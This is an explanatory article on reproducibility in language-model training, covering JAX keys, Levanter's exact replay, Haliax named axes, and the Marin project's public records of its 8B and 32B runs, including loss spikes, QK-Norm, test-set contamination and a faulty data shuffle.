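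Most numerical software keeps a hidden record that changes with every random draw. In NumPy, a standard Python library, the first two draws from seed 0 are 0.549 and 0.715. A program that adds the first draw to twice the second gets 1.979, but if a compiler swapped the draws to save time, the program would get 1.813. In JAX, the programmer instead passes an explicit key to every random function, and the same key always gives the same number, whatever the program did before. JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers* shows key 42 producing −0.0283 twice in a row. To get a fresh number, the programmer splits the key into new ones, and the split is predictable too. One starting key can therefore determine every random choice in a run.

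Levanter also has XLA compile the whole training step, from prediction to weight update, as a single program. Kilaru and Hall present this as a gain in speed, but it should also help with repeatability because the compiler sets the order of operations in advance. On TPUs, that appears to be enough to make results repeatable.

Levanter converts the training text into tokens once and stores them in a cache, which comes out the same whichever machines do the work. Each batch contains the same text every time, and Levanter can fetch batch 80,000, for example, without reading the 79,999 before it. This would let an outsider match the ferry problem to a training step.

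A Levanter checkpoint contains the weights, the main random key and the state of the optimizer, which is the rule that turns computed adjustments into changes in the weights. Levanter also logs the exact version of the code, the configuration and the version of every installed package. If Google takes back a machine at step 80,500 and the last checkpoint is from step 80,000, the program reloads that checkpoint, repeats the 500 steps and arrives at the same weights.

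As evidence of bitwise identity, Hall and colleagues plot four loss curves on top of one another, and only one line is visible. This is a weak test, since curves that differed in the sixth digit would also appear to overlap. Comparing the final weights bit by bit would be a better test.

Hall and colleagues argue that exact replay helps most with loss spikes, sudden rises in the loss that may come from a bug, bad data or bad luck. A developer can go back to just before the spike, change one thing and train again from there. Without exact replay, she couldn't tell whether her change removed the spike or it would have gone away by itself.

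Replay solves only part of this problem. It proves that the spike returns when nothing changes, but any change, even a harmless one, alters the rounding from that step on, and that alone might prevent the spike. To show that her fix works, the developer would also have to try a few changes that shouldn't matter and find that the spike still occurs.

### Named axes and many chips

Exact replay reproduces bugs as faithfully as everything else, so it is useful to have code in which bugs are hard to write. Models store their numbers in tensors, which are blocks of numbers arranged along one or more axes. A batch of 128 examples with 64 measurements each is a tensor with two axes. Most libraries identify axes by position, which allows errors like this one, adapted from Stanford CRFM's *Levanter 1.0 Release Announcement*:

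```python
# Before: axes identified by position
guesses = inputs @ weights     # shape (128, 1)
errors = guesses - answers     # answers: (128,); errors: (128, 128)
```

The programmer wanted 128 errors, one per example. Because the guesses and answers have different shapes, the library compares every guess with every answer and returns 16,384 numbers without warning. With two examples, guesses of 1 and 2 and correct answers of 1 and 2, the average squared error should be zero, but this code would average 0, 1, 1 and 0 and report 0.5. Hall and colleagues write that they and others have each lost days to this exact bug.

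Haliax, a library that CRFM wrote alongside Levanter, gives each axis a name:

```python
# After: axes identified by name
Example = hax.Axis("example", 128)
Feature = hax.Axis("feature", 64)
# inputs: (Example, Feature); weights: (Feature,); answers: (Example,)
guesses = hax.dot(inputs, weights, axis=Feature)   # (Example,)
errors = guesses - answers                         # (Example,)
```

Haliax matches the axes by name, so the subtraction pairs each guess with its own answer. A programmer can still choose the wrong axis.

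Haliax also uses the axis names to divide a model among chips, which all run the same program on different pieces of the data. A developer might tell Haliax to store the weights in slices along the "embed" axis, so that no chip has to hold the whole model, and to divide each batch of text along the "batch" axis. When the chips reach a layer, they gather the weights they need for it, and XLA works out the communication. This setup takes about ten extra lines of code. To divide the arithmetic inside each layer as well, the developer can name two more axes in the same lines, without changing the code that defines the model.

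Hall and colleagues measured speed as the share of the chips' theoretical peak that went into arithmetic the model needs. On a TPU system called v3-256, this was 35.1% for a model of 345 million parameters, 54.4% at 13 billion and 44.6% at 65 billion. Levanter reached 50.9% at 20 billion parameters, and they cite 53.2% to 56.7% for Google's MaxText, a library written for performance, with a model of 22 billion parameters on newer TPUs. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but Levanter's readable code doesn't seem to have slowed it much. The largest model they had trained by then had 6.7 billion parameters, and the figures above that size come from short benchmarks.

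### Where the guarantee stops

Hall and colleagues promise identical results only for the same code on the same hardware configuration. The package's current documentation, Marin's *Levanter*, limits the promise to TPUs. It also says a developer can resume a run on a different number of host machines, but that this "breaks reproducibility for now".

The number of chips matters because it changes how the program groups its sums. Take the fp16 numbers 2,048, 1, 1 and 1. One chip adding them from left to right gets 2,048. Two chips that each add a pair get 2,048 and 2, then combine these to get 2,050. The true total is 2,051. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* sets similar conditions for training on AMD chips: the same number of chips, the same division of work among them and the same library versions.

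Kilaru and Hall seem to claim more when they write that Marin's first large model moved between two generations of TPU during training while "maintaining bit-for-bit reproducibility". This fits the documentation if they mean that each stretch of the run repeats exactly on the hardware that first ran it. Someone repeating the whole run would then need both kinds of TPU and have to switch between them at the same step. The documentation doesn't support the claim if they mean that the two generations produce bit-for-bit identical results.

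Developers can force a fixed order of operations on graphics processors, but OpenXLA warns that this can slow training substantially and will stop some programs from compiling.

New software can change the results too. JAX version 0.5.0 changed a default setting, so the same key now produces different random numbers. A configuration from 2023 will start from different weights under a current version unless someone restores the old setting. An outsider can use Levanter's log of package versions to see what to reinstall, but also needs the right chips, which Google must still be renting out.

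Rerunning an experiment exactly adds no evidence that its conclusion holds in general. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of one ordinary recipe that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Suppose a developer tries a new data filter, with one run before and one after, and perplexity falls from 19.6 to 19.1. Both values are within the range of the five best runs, so she could reproduce the improvement exactly with Levanter and still not know whether the filter helped. The unrepeated experiments on RedPajama-V2's filters have the same weakness.

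To find out, she has to change the seed, which requires a full training run each time. EleutherAI decided against doing this for its own suite because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, according to *Pythia* (2023). Van der Wal and six co-authors (2025) later trained models with nine more seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest had only 410 million parameters. Two of the nine at that size had loss spikes and ended up as outliers, according to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). For much larger models, one run is usually all anyone can afford. Exact replay can help explain what happened in that run, but it can't show what would have happened with another seed. A repeatable data order can also be a bad one, as Marin's developers learned from a faulty shuffle in 2025.

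Marin now maintains Levanter in its main code repository, next to Haliax, and publishes it as a package called marin-levanter. Bug reports and proposed changes also go to that repository. Keeping the code together makes Marin's experiments easier to repeat, because a single version of the repository can identify both an experiment's script and the training code it uses.

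## Marin opens in 2025: experiments in public and the 8B model

David Hall, the lead author of Levanter, and Percy Liang began Marin at CRFM in 2024. The oldest entries in Marin's public list of reports date from May of that year. By August the team had tried to reproduce two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and DCLM, the latter named after its filtered web training dataset. Marin's report on the DCLM work lists five attempts. The first had many loss spikes, and the team concluded that an optimizer setting it had not initially copied from the DCLM paper was important. Hall and Liang announced the project in May 2025, together with its first finished model, Marin 8B.

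In Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, Liang classes models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral as open-weight, not open source. Open-source software involves public collaboration as well as published code. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, anyone can read the list of known problems, propose a fix and follow the debate over whether to accept it. By the time people can download a finished model, the developer has already made all the decisions. Kilaru and Hall describe Marin as an attempt to open the whole scientific process behind a model, and in its introduction the project invites anyone to contribute an architecture, a training algorithm, a dataset or an evaluation.

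### An experiment that failed

Marin records each experiment as a GitHub issue, a numbered public page for a description, a hypothesis or goal, and the results. Issue 898, from March 2025, concerned the 8B model's poor performance after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example conversations. Before fine-tuning, the team had trained the model on nearly 5 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate. The same fine-tuning code had worked normally on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

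The hypothesis was that the learning rate hadn't come down far enough. It had stopped at 0.00017, which is closer to the highest rate used for OLMo 2 7B (0.0003) than to that model's final rate (0.00003). The plan for the experiment, codenamed Raccoon, was to continue the cooldown to 0.000017 and then fine-tune again.

An experiment also has to exist as code. In Marin's method, a contributor writes it as a Python script and submits it in a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main repository. The script describes a graph of steps, each of which may depend on earlier ones. A simple graph might look like this:

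```
raw pages -> filtered pages -> tokens -> model -> benchmark scores
```

Marin's *Executor framework* explains that each step has a name, a function and a configuration. The step writes its output to a location whose name includes a hash, a short code computed from the step's settings and everything the step depends on. If a developer lowers the filter's minimum page length from 50 words to 20, the filtered pages and everything that depends on them get new hashes, but the raw pages keep their old one, so the two versions of the experiment can share them. An outsider could find out how the ferry problem reached a model by tracing the graph back from the model to the filter and the source. However, the hash covers only the settings that the programmer marks as versioned, so changing an unmarked one doesn't change the name.

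During a run, its loss appears on Weights & Biases, a service that charts training runs. Raccoon's loss fell for most of the run, then began to rise when the learning rate reached about 0.000022. Fine-tuning went better, but the model still scored only about 4 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests. When the team lowered the learning rate further, the loss rose more. Neither turning off weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, nor resetting the optimizer made a difference. Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon* gives no firm explanation for the rise.

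The next attempt, Spoonbill (issue 916), stopped lowering the learning rate at 0.00003, above the point where Raccoon had gone wrong, and added a little instruction data. The loss rose at about the same point, or a little earlier, according to Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*. The team then repeated the run while recording the size of the numbers in each part of the model, and found that the numbers in the last matrix were growing out of control.

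That matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score $x_i$, which the model turns into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{x_j}.$$

Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting. The remedy was z-loss, an extra penalty of $\alpha(\log Z)^2$, with $\alpha = 0.0001$. With only two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 would give a penalty of about 0.0005, while scores of 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities but a penalty of about 1.04.

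The loss stopped rising once the team added the z-loss penalty. Marin's retrospective on the 8B run reports that in models trained from scratch, z-loss actually makes the last matrix larger and shrinks a scaling factor just before it. The team also suspected that the learning-rate schedule had caused the large numbers. Marin's *Experiment 950* describes a test of this using three 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens.

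The public record of this work is useful but incomplete. Raccoon's report says that fine-tuning improved, but has only a placeholder for the link to the evidence. Spoonbill's report ends with a promise to update it when the new run finishes, so the problem appears unsolved there. The answer is in the retrospective and in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, which lists one-line conclusions for many experiments.

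Many of those conclusions are negative. Converting Wikipedia, arXiv or Stack Exchange text to Markdown, a simple formatting language, brought "no major improvement" in three tests, and a well-known method for choosing settings as models grow was "not worth it". A one-line conclusion can also omit a lot of detail. The one for 8-bit training is that it is "much faster on the right hardware" but may take longer to reach a given loss. In *620 Int8 Training*, Wang found that using 8-bit numbers for some of the arithmetic raised use of the chips' peak capacity from 57% to 60%, with a loss within 1% of the original.

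### The speedrun and the Datashop

Marin also set up two ways to contribute without joining the main run. One is the speedrun, a contest to find the most efficient way to train a model to a given quality. Entrants choose their own compute budget, so the leaderboard needs a Pareto frontier, the set of entries that no other entry beats on both compute and quality. Suppose three entries use 1, 2 and 3 units of compute and reach losses of 3.5, 3.3 and 3.4. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not because the second reaches a lower loss with less compute.

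In September 2025, Xu reported four runs in *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, with models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. He matched their configurations to earlier Llama-architecture runs from an existing pull request, which makes the two designs easy to compare. A university course also set the speedrun as coursework, in *Project1*. Gains on such small models may not carry over to large ones, and a new method can look good just because nobody tuned the old one properly. A 2025 Marin study of ten optimizers found much smaller speed-ups than the optimizers' inventors had claimed.

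The Datashop let contributors upload a dataset or write a prompt describing the kind of text they wanted. For a prompt, a language model would rate a small sample of documents, and a classifier trained on those ratings would score the whole collection. This takes less compute than running a large model on billions of pages. The team used the method to find science pages and had a model rephrase them as questions and answers. The result made up only 0.1% of the data in the last stage of the 8B run. A search for exact words can miss contamination in rephrased text.

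### Training the 8B model

Google donated the computing through its TPU Research Cloud. Marin chose a model of about 8 billion parameters because the chips it could initially reserve were too few to train a larger one for long enough. It copied the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, including its 32 layers, and used the Llama 3 tokenizer after testing it against two others. The finished model was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens. Training took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

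The Marin team didn't know the best training recipe, so it started with what it had and expected to make changes along the way. It called this the "Tootsie" process, after the Tootsie Roll, a candy whose makers supposedly mix some of each day's batch into the next. The team later named each phase after an animal.

| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | Main data | Learning rate | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
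| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | DCLM web pages (92.6%), code, mathematics | 0.001, with regular dips | 4.2 million |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | The same | 0.0017 | 12.6 million |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | Better-filtered DCLM pages and code (70%); papers, mathematics, reference text (30%) | Down to 0.00017 | 12.6 million |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Nemotron-CC web text, code | Back up to 0.0017 | 12.6 million |
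| Starling | 11.1 to 12.4 | Nemotron-CC (70%); code, papers, mathematics, question-and-answer text (30%) | Down to 0.000017 | 16.8 million |
| Deeper Starling | 12.4 to 12.7 | The same | 0.000017 | 16.8 million |

Most developers fix the length of a run in advance and lower the learning rate along a smooth curve. Marin didn't know how long it would have the chips, so it used a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate high for as long as needed and then lowers it. Marin had concluded from one of its experiments that the smooth curve gave the best results and that warmup-stable-decay "isn't terrible". In the theory behind the schedule, training is like following a river down a valley. A high rate moves the model downstream quickly but keeps bouncing it up the valley's sides, which adds to the loss until the rate is lowered and the model can settle.

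In Kestrel, the team briefly lowered the learning rate at regular intervals to get a better measure of the model's quality, first for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 and, after step 200,000, for 2,000 in every 20,000. The longer dips reduced the loss on text resembling the training data but raised it on tweets in African American English, posts from 100 Reddit forums and posts from 4chan. The team found that those test texts ended with a space, which the training texts did not, and that the model gave this space a lower probability when the learning rate was lower. The higher loss was therefore not good evidence that the model was getting worse at informal language.

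The Ocelot phase began when Google gave the team a larger machine. To use it well, the team tripled the batch size (one passage of the retrospective gives the increase as 50%, but its token counts show a tripling) and multiplied the learning rate by about $\sqrt{3}$.

Marin changed the data because it was running out of DCLM text. At 3.78 trillion tokens, the team began what could have been the final cooldown. It then got more time, so it raised the learning rate again and switched to Nemotron-CC, a newer collection of web text from NVIDIA, mixing old and new data for the first 2,000 steps. The team expected a large loss spike, but the loss rose only modestly and settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. The Starling phase began when time was running short again.

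### Choosing data for the cooldowns

To find out what "better data" meant, the team took a mostly trained model and ran short cooldowns with 70% ordinary data and 30% from a candidate source. Sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but did not raise benchmark scores. The team attributes this to scholarly sources displacing ordinary web text, which contains more material laid out like a test, such as multiple-choice questions. Scores improved when FLAN, a Google collection of tasks written as instructions and answers, made up half of the added data, but FLAN on its own did worse than the ordinary data.

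The team then left FLAN out of Jellyfish because they distrusted its repetitive templates. In a later side run, adding FLAN didn't improve the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which went from 65.3 to 65.1. Starling's data mix still included 3% FLAN. The small tests support adding some FLAN, but the side run doesn't, and nobody ran Starling without it.

Marin's planning became more careful. In April 2025, *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* acknowledged that earlier tests had not properly controlled for the effect of changing data mid-run. It listed four mixes to compare and the losses for judging which was best.

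### The mistakes

Hall wrote parts of the retrospective in the first person, and he is frank about errors. One of its closing lessons is that "Tootsie means having to say you're sorry kind of a lot." The main ones are:

- For the first 2.7 trillion tokens the model used Llama 2's settings for encoding the position of each token, when the team had meant to copy Llama 3's. Hall corrected this at the start of Ocelot. A brief loss spike followed, which the team blamed on the correction but didn't investigate.
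- In Ocelot, the team began to test a running average of recent weights, which usually performs better than the latest weights alone. Hall set up the average the wrong way round, so the early tests showed little difference.
- The team left out z-loss at the start to keep things simple, and then lost weeks of March and April to the problem it would have prevented.
- Jellyfish omitted several sets of synthetic mathematics problems. Adding them in a side run raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems much like the ferry question, from 50.9 to 61.1.

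The retrospective also recommends the Tootsie process, since the model survived every change and ended up strong. This is good evidence that a run can survive such changes, but only weak evidence that they helped, because Marin had no second run with a fixed recipe to compare. At the start of Ocelot alone, Marin switched machines, raised the batch size and learning rate, and changed the schedule and position settings. Levanter could replay that stretch exactly, but learning what each change did would require making them one at a time.

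### Against Llama and OLMo 2

In May 2025 Marin compared its base model with other base models on 19 tests. The model scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on 14, the same on two and lower on three. It scored higher than OLMo 2 7B, the strongest other fully open model in the comparison, on 16 tests and lower on three.

| Test | Marin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
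| MMLU, with five worked examples | 67.6 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 36.5 | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 63.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.3 | 32.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 82.1 | 83.5 | 86.1 |

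The project's introduction, as copied in Marin's code repository, calls this the first open-source 8-billion-parameter model to outperform Llama 3.1 8B. The average scores in the table support that claim. Marin tested all three models with the same software and default settings, which matters because small changes in a prompt can move a score by several points. Marin and Llama also share an architecture, so the difference in their scores must come mostly from the data and training.

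But the amount of training and the data both vary, so the comparison can't show which recipe is more efficient. The "16 of 19" result is also less decisive than it sounds. MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, each appear twice. Four of the 14 wins are by less than one point, and a score of 75% on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone.

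Contamination is a bigger worry. Marin attaches a caveat to all its results because test questions are known to appear in DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Dolmino, which the Allen Institute assembled for OLMo 2's cooldown. Llama 3's training data was contaminated too, so it's hard to say which model's scores benefited more. The Dolmino mathematics data used in Starling includes a component named GSM8K. The benchmark has separate training questions, so this doesn't prove that the model saw the test, but it had certainly trained on similar questions. OLMo 2 also trained on Dolmino and scored 6.3 points higher than Marin on GSM8K.

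The published small trials show that the team had also kept data sources for its first cooldown because they raised benchmark scores, so benchmarks influenced the model through the choice of data as well.

The fine-tuned version, Marin 8B Instruct, was less impressive. It averaged 43.8 on ten tests, against 50.0 for Tulu, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct averaged 39.8, partly because the testing software gave it 0.6% on a coding test when its answers didn't fit the expected template. Without the two tests distorted in this way, Meta's model led Marin by 46.8 to 46.2, and OLMo 2 Instruct averaged 44.6. According to Marin's model card, the 8B model had no safety tuning or safety evaluation.

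### What was new

BLOOM and OLMo had published logs and checkpoints before Marin, and CRFM had released the logs of failed runs with its GPT-2 copies in 2021. Marin 8B offered far fewer checkpoints than Pythia, since its model card lists only six for the base model.

Marin added the experiments around the main run and the code that connects each result to its data. Many of the experiment records state the hypothesis and include failures. For example, Markdown versions of Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange brought no major improvement in testing. The team still included all three in the final cooldown because it wanted the model to handle Markdown better, which the benchmarks barely measure. Readers could not have learned about those test results from the finished dataset alone. Marin also gave outsiders a defined way to contribute, which earlier releases of finished models did not need to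 do.

Marin's openness has gaps. Kilaru and Hall write that Marin released its data under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but according to the retrospective, the Markdown datasets keep the licences of the original documents. About 22% of the Starling mix was synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, written by models whose own training data may not be public. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* should chart the runs that led up to the first cooldown, but readers instead see a notice that those runs belong to a private project.

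Marin promises to share its work "in real-time", but the 8B run was over by the time of the announcement. Few outsiders would have known to look for the wrong position settings while they were still easy to fix. Outsiders had a better chance of catching problems early in the next model, which has 32 billion parameters and had been trained on only 1.3 trillion tokens when Marin wrote the retrospective.

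## The 32B run, its failures, and the move to Open Athena

While the 32-billion-parameter run was still going, Liang posted its loss curve, which was full of spikes. Some outsiders replied that the run was doomed, while others thought it would be fine. The team finished the model later in 2025, after changing its architecture partway through and doing the whole cooldown twice. Marin's retrospective on the run describes each failure in enough detail for readers to check the team's explanations against its numbers.

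| Phase | Steps | Tokens | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style model | 0 to 80,000 | 2.679 trillion | Scaled up the 8B recipe |
| Recovery attempts | 80,000 to about 82,000 | Short runs, discarded | Rebuilt the optimizer's state; tried another optimizer |
| QK-Norm | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.684 trillion | Changed the attention step |
| Bison cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion, discarded | Reused the 8B model's final data mix |
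| Mantis cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | Changed the shuffle, mathematics data and code data |

### Loss spikes and failed repairs

The team kept the 8B model's optimizer and schedule and turned on z-loss from the start. They reused the Phoenix phase's data mix, about 97% of which was NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Each step covered about 34 million tokens, far more than at any point in the 8B run. The model had the same dimensions as the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B.

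The loss spiked much more often than it had in the smaller model. Many of the people the team consulted thought this was acceptable as long as the loss recovered quickly, which it did. The model was also well ahead of the 8B at equal compute. The team kept going and added safeguards:

- At step 56,400 it tightened the limit on the gradient norm, the overall size of the adjustments computed in one step. The norm was usually about 0.2, and much higher values often came just before a spike, so the team lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.2.
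- At about step 72,200 it also limited the change actually made to the weights, after the optimizer had rescaled the adjustments. The program shrank any change more than two standard deviations above the recent average.
- On a tip from Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute, it added an option to skip such outlying changes altogether, as OLMo's code does.

These measures may have made the spikes milder, but they didn't stop them. The team also accidentally turned off the second safeguard from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made things worse.

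Then the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. The rise was tiny in absolute terms, but everyone the team had asked considered a lasting shift a bad sign, according to Marin's working report on the spikes. The team went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and tried to save the run without altering the model. It rebuilt the optimizer's state, including the history of recent updates that the safeguards relied on, in an attempt it called "necromancy". Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team then switched to a newer optimizer, Muon, and the loss looked good at first but later began to climb. Since nobody had tuned Muon for this model, the failure is only weak evidence against it.

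### What QK-Norm does

The team finally changed the attention step. For every token, each attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out this step) computes two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$. It scores earlier token $j$ for current token $i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

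Here $d$ is the number of entries in each list, 128 in this model.

Nothing in these formulas stops the queries and keys from growing during training. If two earlier tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the head gives them weights of about 52% and 48%. A training step that raises the second score to 2.1 swaps the two weights, which is a small change. If every query and key were ten times larger, the scores would be 200 and 190, and the first token would get more than 99.99% of the weight. The same proportional change would raise the second score to 210 and move almost all the weight to the second token. A small change to the model can then have a large effect on its predictions, which is one way a loss spike can happen.

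QK-Norm rescales each query and key before the head multiplies them:

$$\hat q = g \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m q_m^2}},$$

and likewise for $k$. The multipliers $g$ are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the multipliers all equal 1, each rescaled list has length $\sqrt{d}$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, or about 11.3. Training can increase the multipliers, so the limit isn't absolute, but the scores can no longer grow just because the raw queries and keys do. These are the same scores that overflowed fp16 in CRFM's GPT-2 runs.

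The team added QK-Norm by switching to the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which is otherwise the same. It kept the weights from step 80,000 and the optimizer's state, and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The spikes disappeared after the switch. The loss jumped at first, but caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens according to the working report, or 10 billion (about 300 steps) according to the retrospective.

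QK-Norm probably fixed the problem. The failed rescues serve as a rough control, because they started from the same checkpoint and relapsed, but the team didn't run the new architecture without the renewed warm-up. Marin's trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had been smooth without QK-Norm, and Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so the fix doesn't show that large models need it. The team suspects that better-tuned settings might also have worked.

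### Test questions in the cache

The first cooldown, Bison, mixed 70% ordinary data with 30% from the sources used in the 8B model's Starling cooldown. The resulting model roughly matched OLMo 2 32B on most tests but scored 54.7 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The score looked much more normal with a different prompt format.

The team traced this to contamination. Its copy of the Dolmino mathematics data included a file of GSM8K's test questions. Someone had already changed the preprocessing code to drop that file, but the training program used an older copy of the processed data stored on the cluster.

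To explain how contamination could lower a score instead of raising it, the team pointed to the formatting. GSM8K's original solutions contain calculator tags, and the standard test software includes them in its worked examples. The Dolmino copy leaves them out. For the ferry problem, the two versions of the first step would look like this:

```
Original:  14 * 9 = <<14*9=126>>126 cars a day
Dolmino:   14 * 9 = 126 cars a day
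```

The team found that the model gave very low probabilities to the tags, and concluded that it had learned these questions so firmly in one format that it did poorly in the other. This explanation fits the recovery under different prompts, but is probably incomplete. OLMo 2 had also trained on Dolmino, yet it scored 76.4 with the tags in place. Bison also did poorly on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark that the team had no reason to think was contaminated.

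The fault may also affect the 8B model, because Bison's mix was a copy of Starling's. If Starling used the same stored file, the 8B's GSM8K score of 61.3 is unreliable too.

### A shuffle that left the data in order

Near step 190,000, Bison's training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The loss on held-out text didn't change, so the shift came from the training text rather than a sudden change in the model's ability. The training text had changed even though the team had kept the same data mix.

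Levanter has to put the data in a scrambled order that it can reproduce exactly, and it has to find any item in that order without storing a huge list. Marin had used a formula called a linear congruential permutation. At position $x$ in the order, the program reads item

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the number of items and "mod" means the remainder after division by $N$. If $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, the program reads every item exactly once.

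Suppose 16 documents, numbered 0 to 15, are stored in order in four files of four. With $a = 15$ and $b = 0$, the formula gives 0, 15, 14, 13, 12 and so on, so after the first document the program reads the collection backwards, and each batch of four comes mostly from one file. With $a = 5$, the formula happens to put one document from every file into each batch. The quality of the shuffle therefore depends on $a$. In a dataset of a million items, a step size of 11 would take the program from one end to the other over about 91,000 reads, and if the early files differ from the late ones, the training loss will drift or jump.

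For the second cooldown, Marin switched to a Feistel permutation. It writes the position in binary, splits the digits into a left half $L$ and a right half $R$, and repeats this step several times:

$$(L, R) \to (R,\; L \oplus F(R)).$$

The operation $\oplus$ compares two binary numbers digit by digit and returns 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. $F$ is a scrambling function that changes each round. For 16 documents, each half is a number from 0 to 3. Suppose $F$ turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 0, 3 in the first round and into 2, 3, 1, 0 in the second. Position 9 is 1001 in binary, so $L = 2$ and $R = 1$. The first round gives $(1,\, 2 \oplus 3) = (1, 1)$, and the second gives $(1,\, 1 \oplus 3) = (1, 2)$. The program reads document $4 \times 1 + 2 = 6$, from file B. No two positions lead to the same document, because anyone who knows $F$ can undo each round.

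| Method | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $a = 15$ | A D D D | D C C C | C B B B | B A A A |
| Linear, $a = 5$ | A B C D | B C D A | C D A B | D A B C |
| Feistel, two rounds | B D A D | A C B C | D B C B | C A D A |

Like random batches, the Feistel batches aren't perfectly even, but a good mix no longer depends on a lucky step size. Levanter also takes a fixed share of each batch from every dataset, which the team had expected to make up for a weak shuffle. This keeps the balance between datasets steady but doesn't change the order within each one.

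### Bison against Mantis

The team returned to step 160,000 and ran the second cooldown, Mantis, with the new shuffle. It also replaced Dolmino's math data with MegaMath, another public collection. At about step 174,000, it added educational Python code.

| Test | Bison | Mantis | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval (writing Python) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
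| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| BBH | 55.2 | 59.6 | 56.1 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| WSC | 82.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |

Mantis scored higher than Bison on 13 tests and lower on six, mostly by very little. The three coding and mathematics tests account for about three-quarters of the gain in the average. The new mathematics and code data would be expected to improve those tests, so the scores don't show how much the shuffle helped. The jump in training loss did not recur and the loss on all held-out text improved, which is better evidence for the shuffle, though the data changes could also have contributed. Another cooldown with only the shuffle changed would have isolated its effect, but it would have required another trillion tokens.

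Marin's model also did better against OLMo 2 32B after the second cooldown. Bison was slightly behind OLMo 2 on average, while Mantis beat it on 14 of the 19 tests. Among open-weight models, Mantis was level with Google's Gemma 3 27B (65.1) but behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B (68.1) and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano (68.6), which has only 12 billion parameters and scored 68.3 on MATH. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin later compared more models on 42 tests and found its own tied in win rate with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B, which came out a month later and is clearly better at mathematics and coding.

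### What the record is worth to another team

Someone who downloaded only the finished weights could see that the model uses QK-Norm, but not that it trained without it for the first 2.7 trillion tokens or that there had been spikes. She would also find no trace of the contaminated file, because Mantis restarted from a checkpoint that had not been trained on Bison's data. If Marin had released Bison instead, she could have compared its loss on the GSM8K questions with its loss on paraphrases, but the low score would have given her little reason to suspect contamination. She could not infer the faulty shuffle from any set of weights.

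Marin's model card lists the training phases and the scores of both cooldowns, but the explanation of why there were two is in the retrospective it links to.

Bison wasted more compute than any other mistake. The discarded cooldown took about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual estimate, a third of the compute used to train the entire 8B model. A team that reads the record can avoid a similar loss by checking its stored data for test files and plotting the order in which its program reads the data. Both checks take almost no compute. The record also includes a worked example of adding QK-Norm to an unstable run without starting again.

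The Allen Institute (Ai2) makes the general case for sharing such work in *Open by design* (2026). Its internal research estimated that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model. That is an upper figure from an organisation that raises money for open research. Other teams would save only the exploration that applies to their own models.

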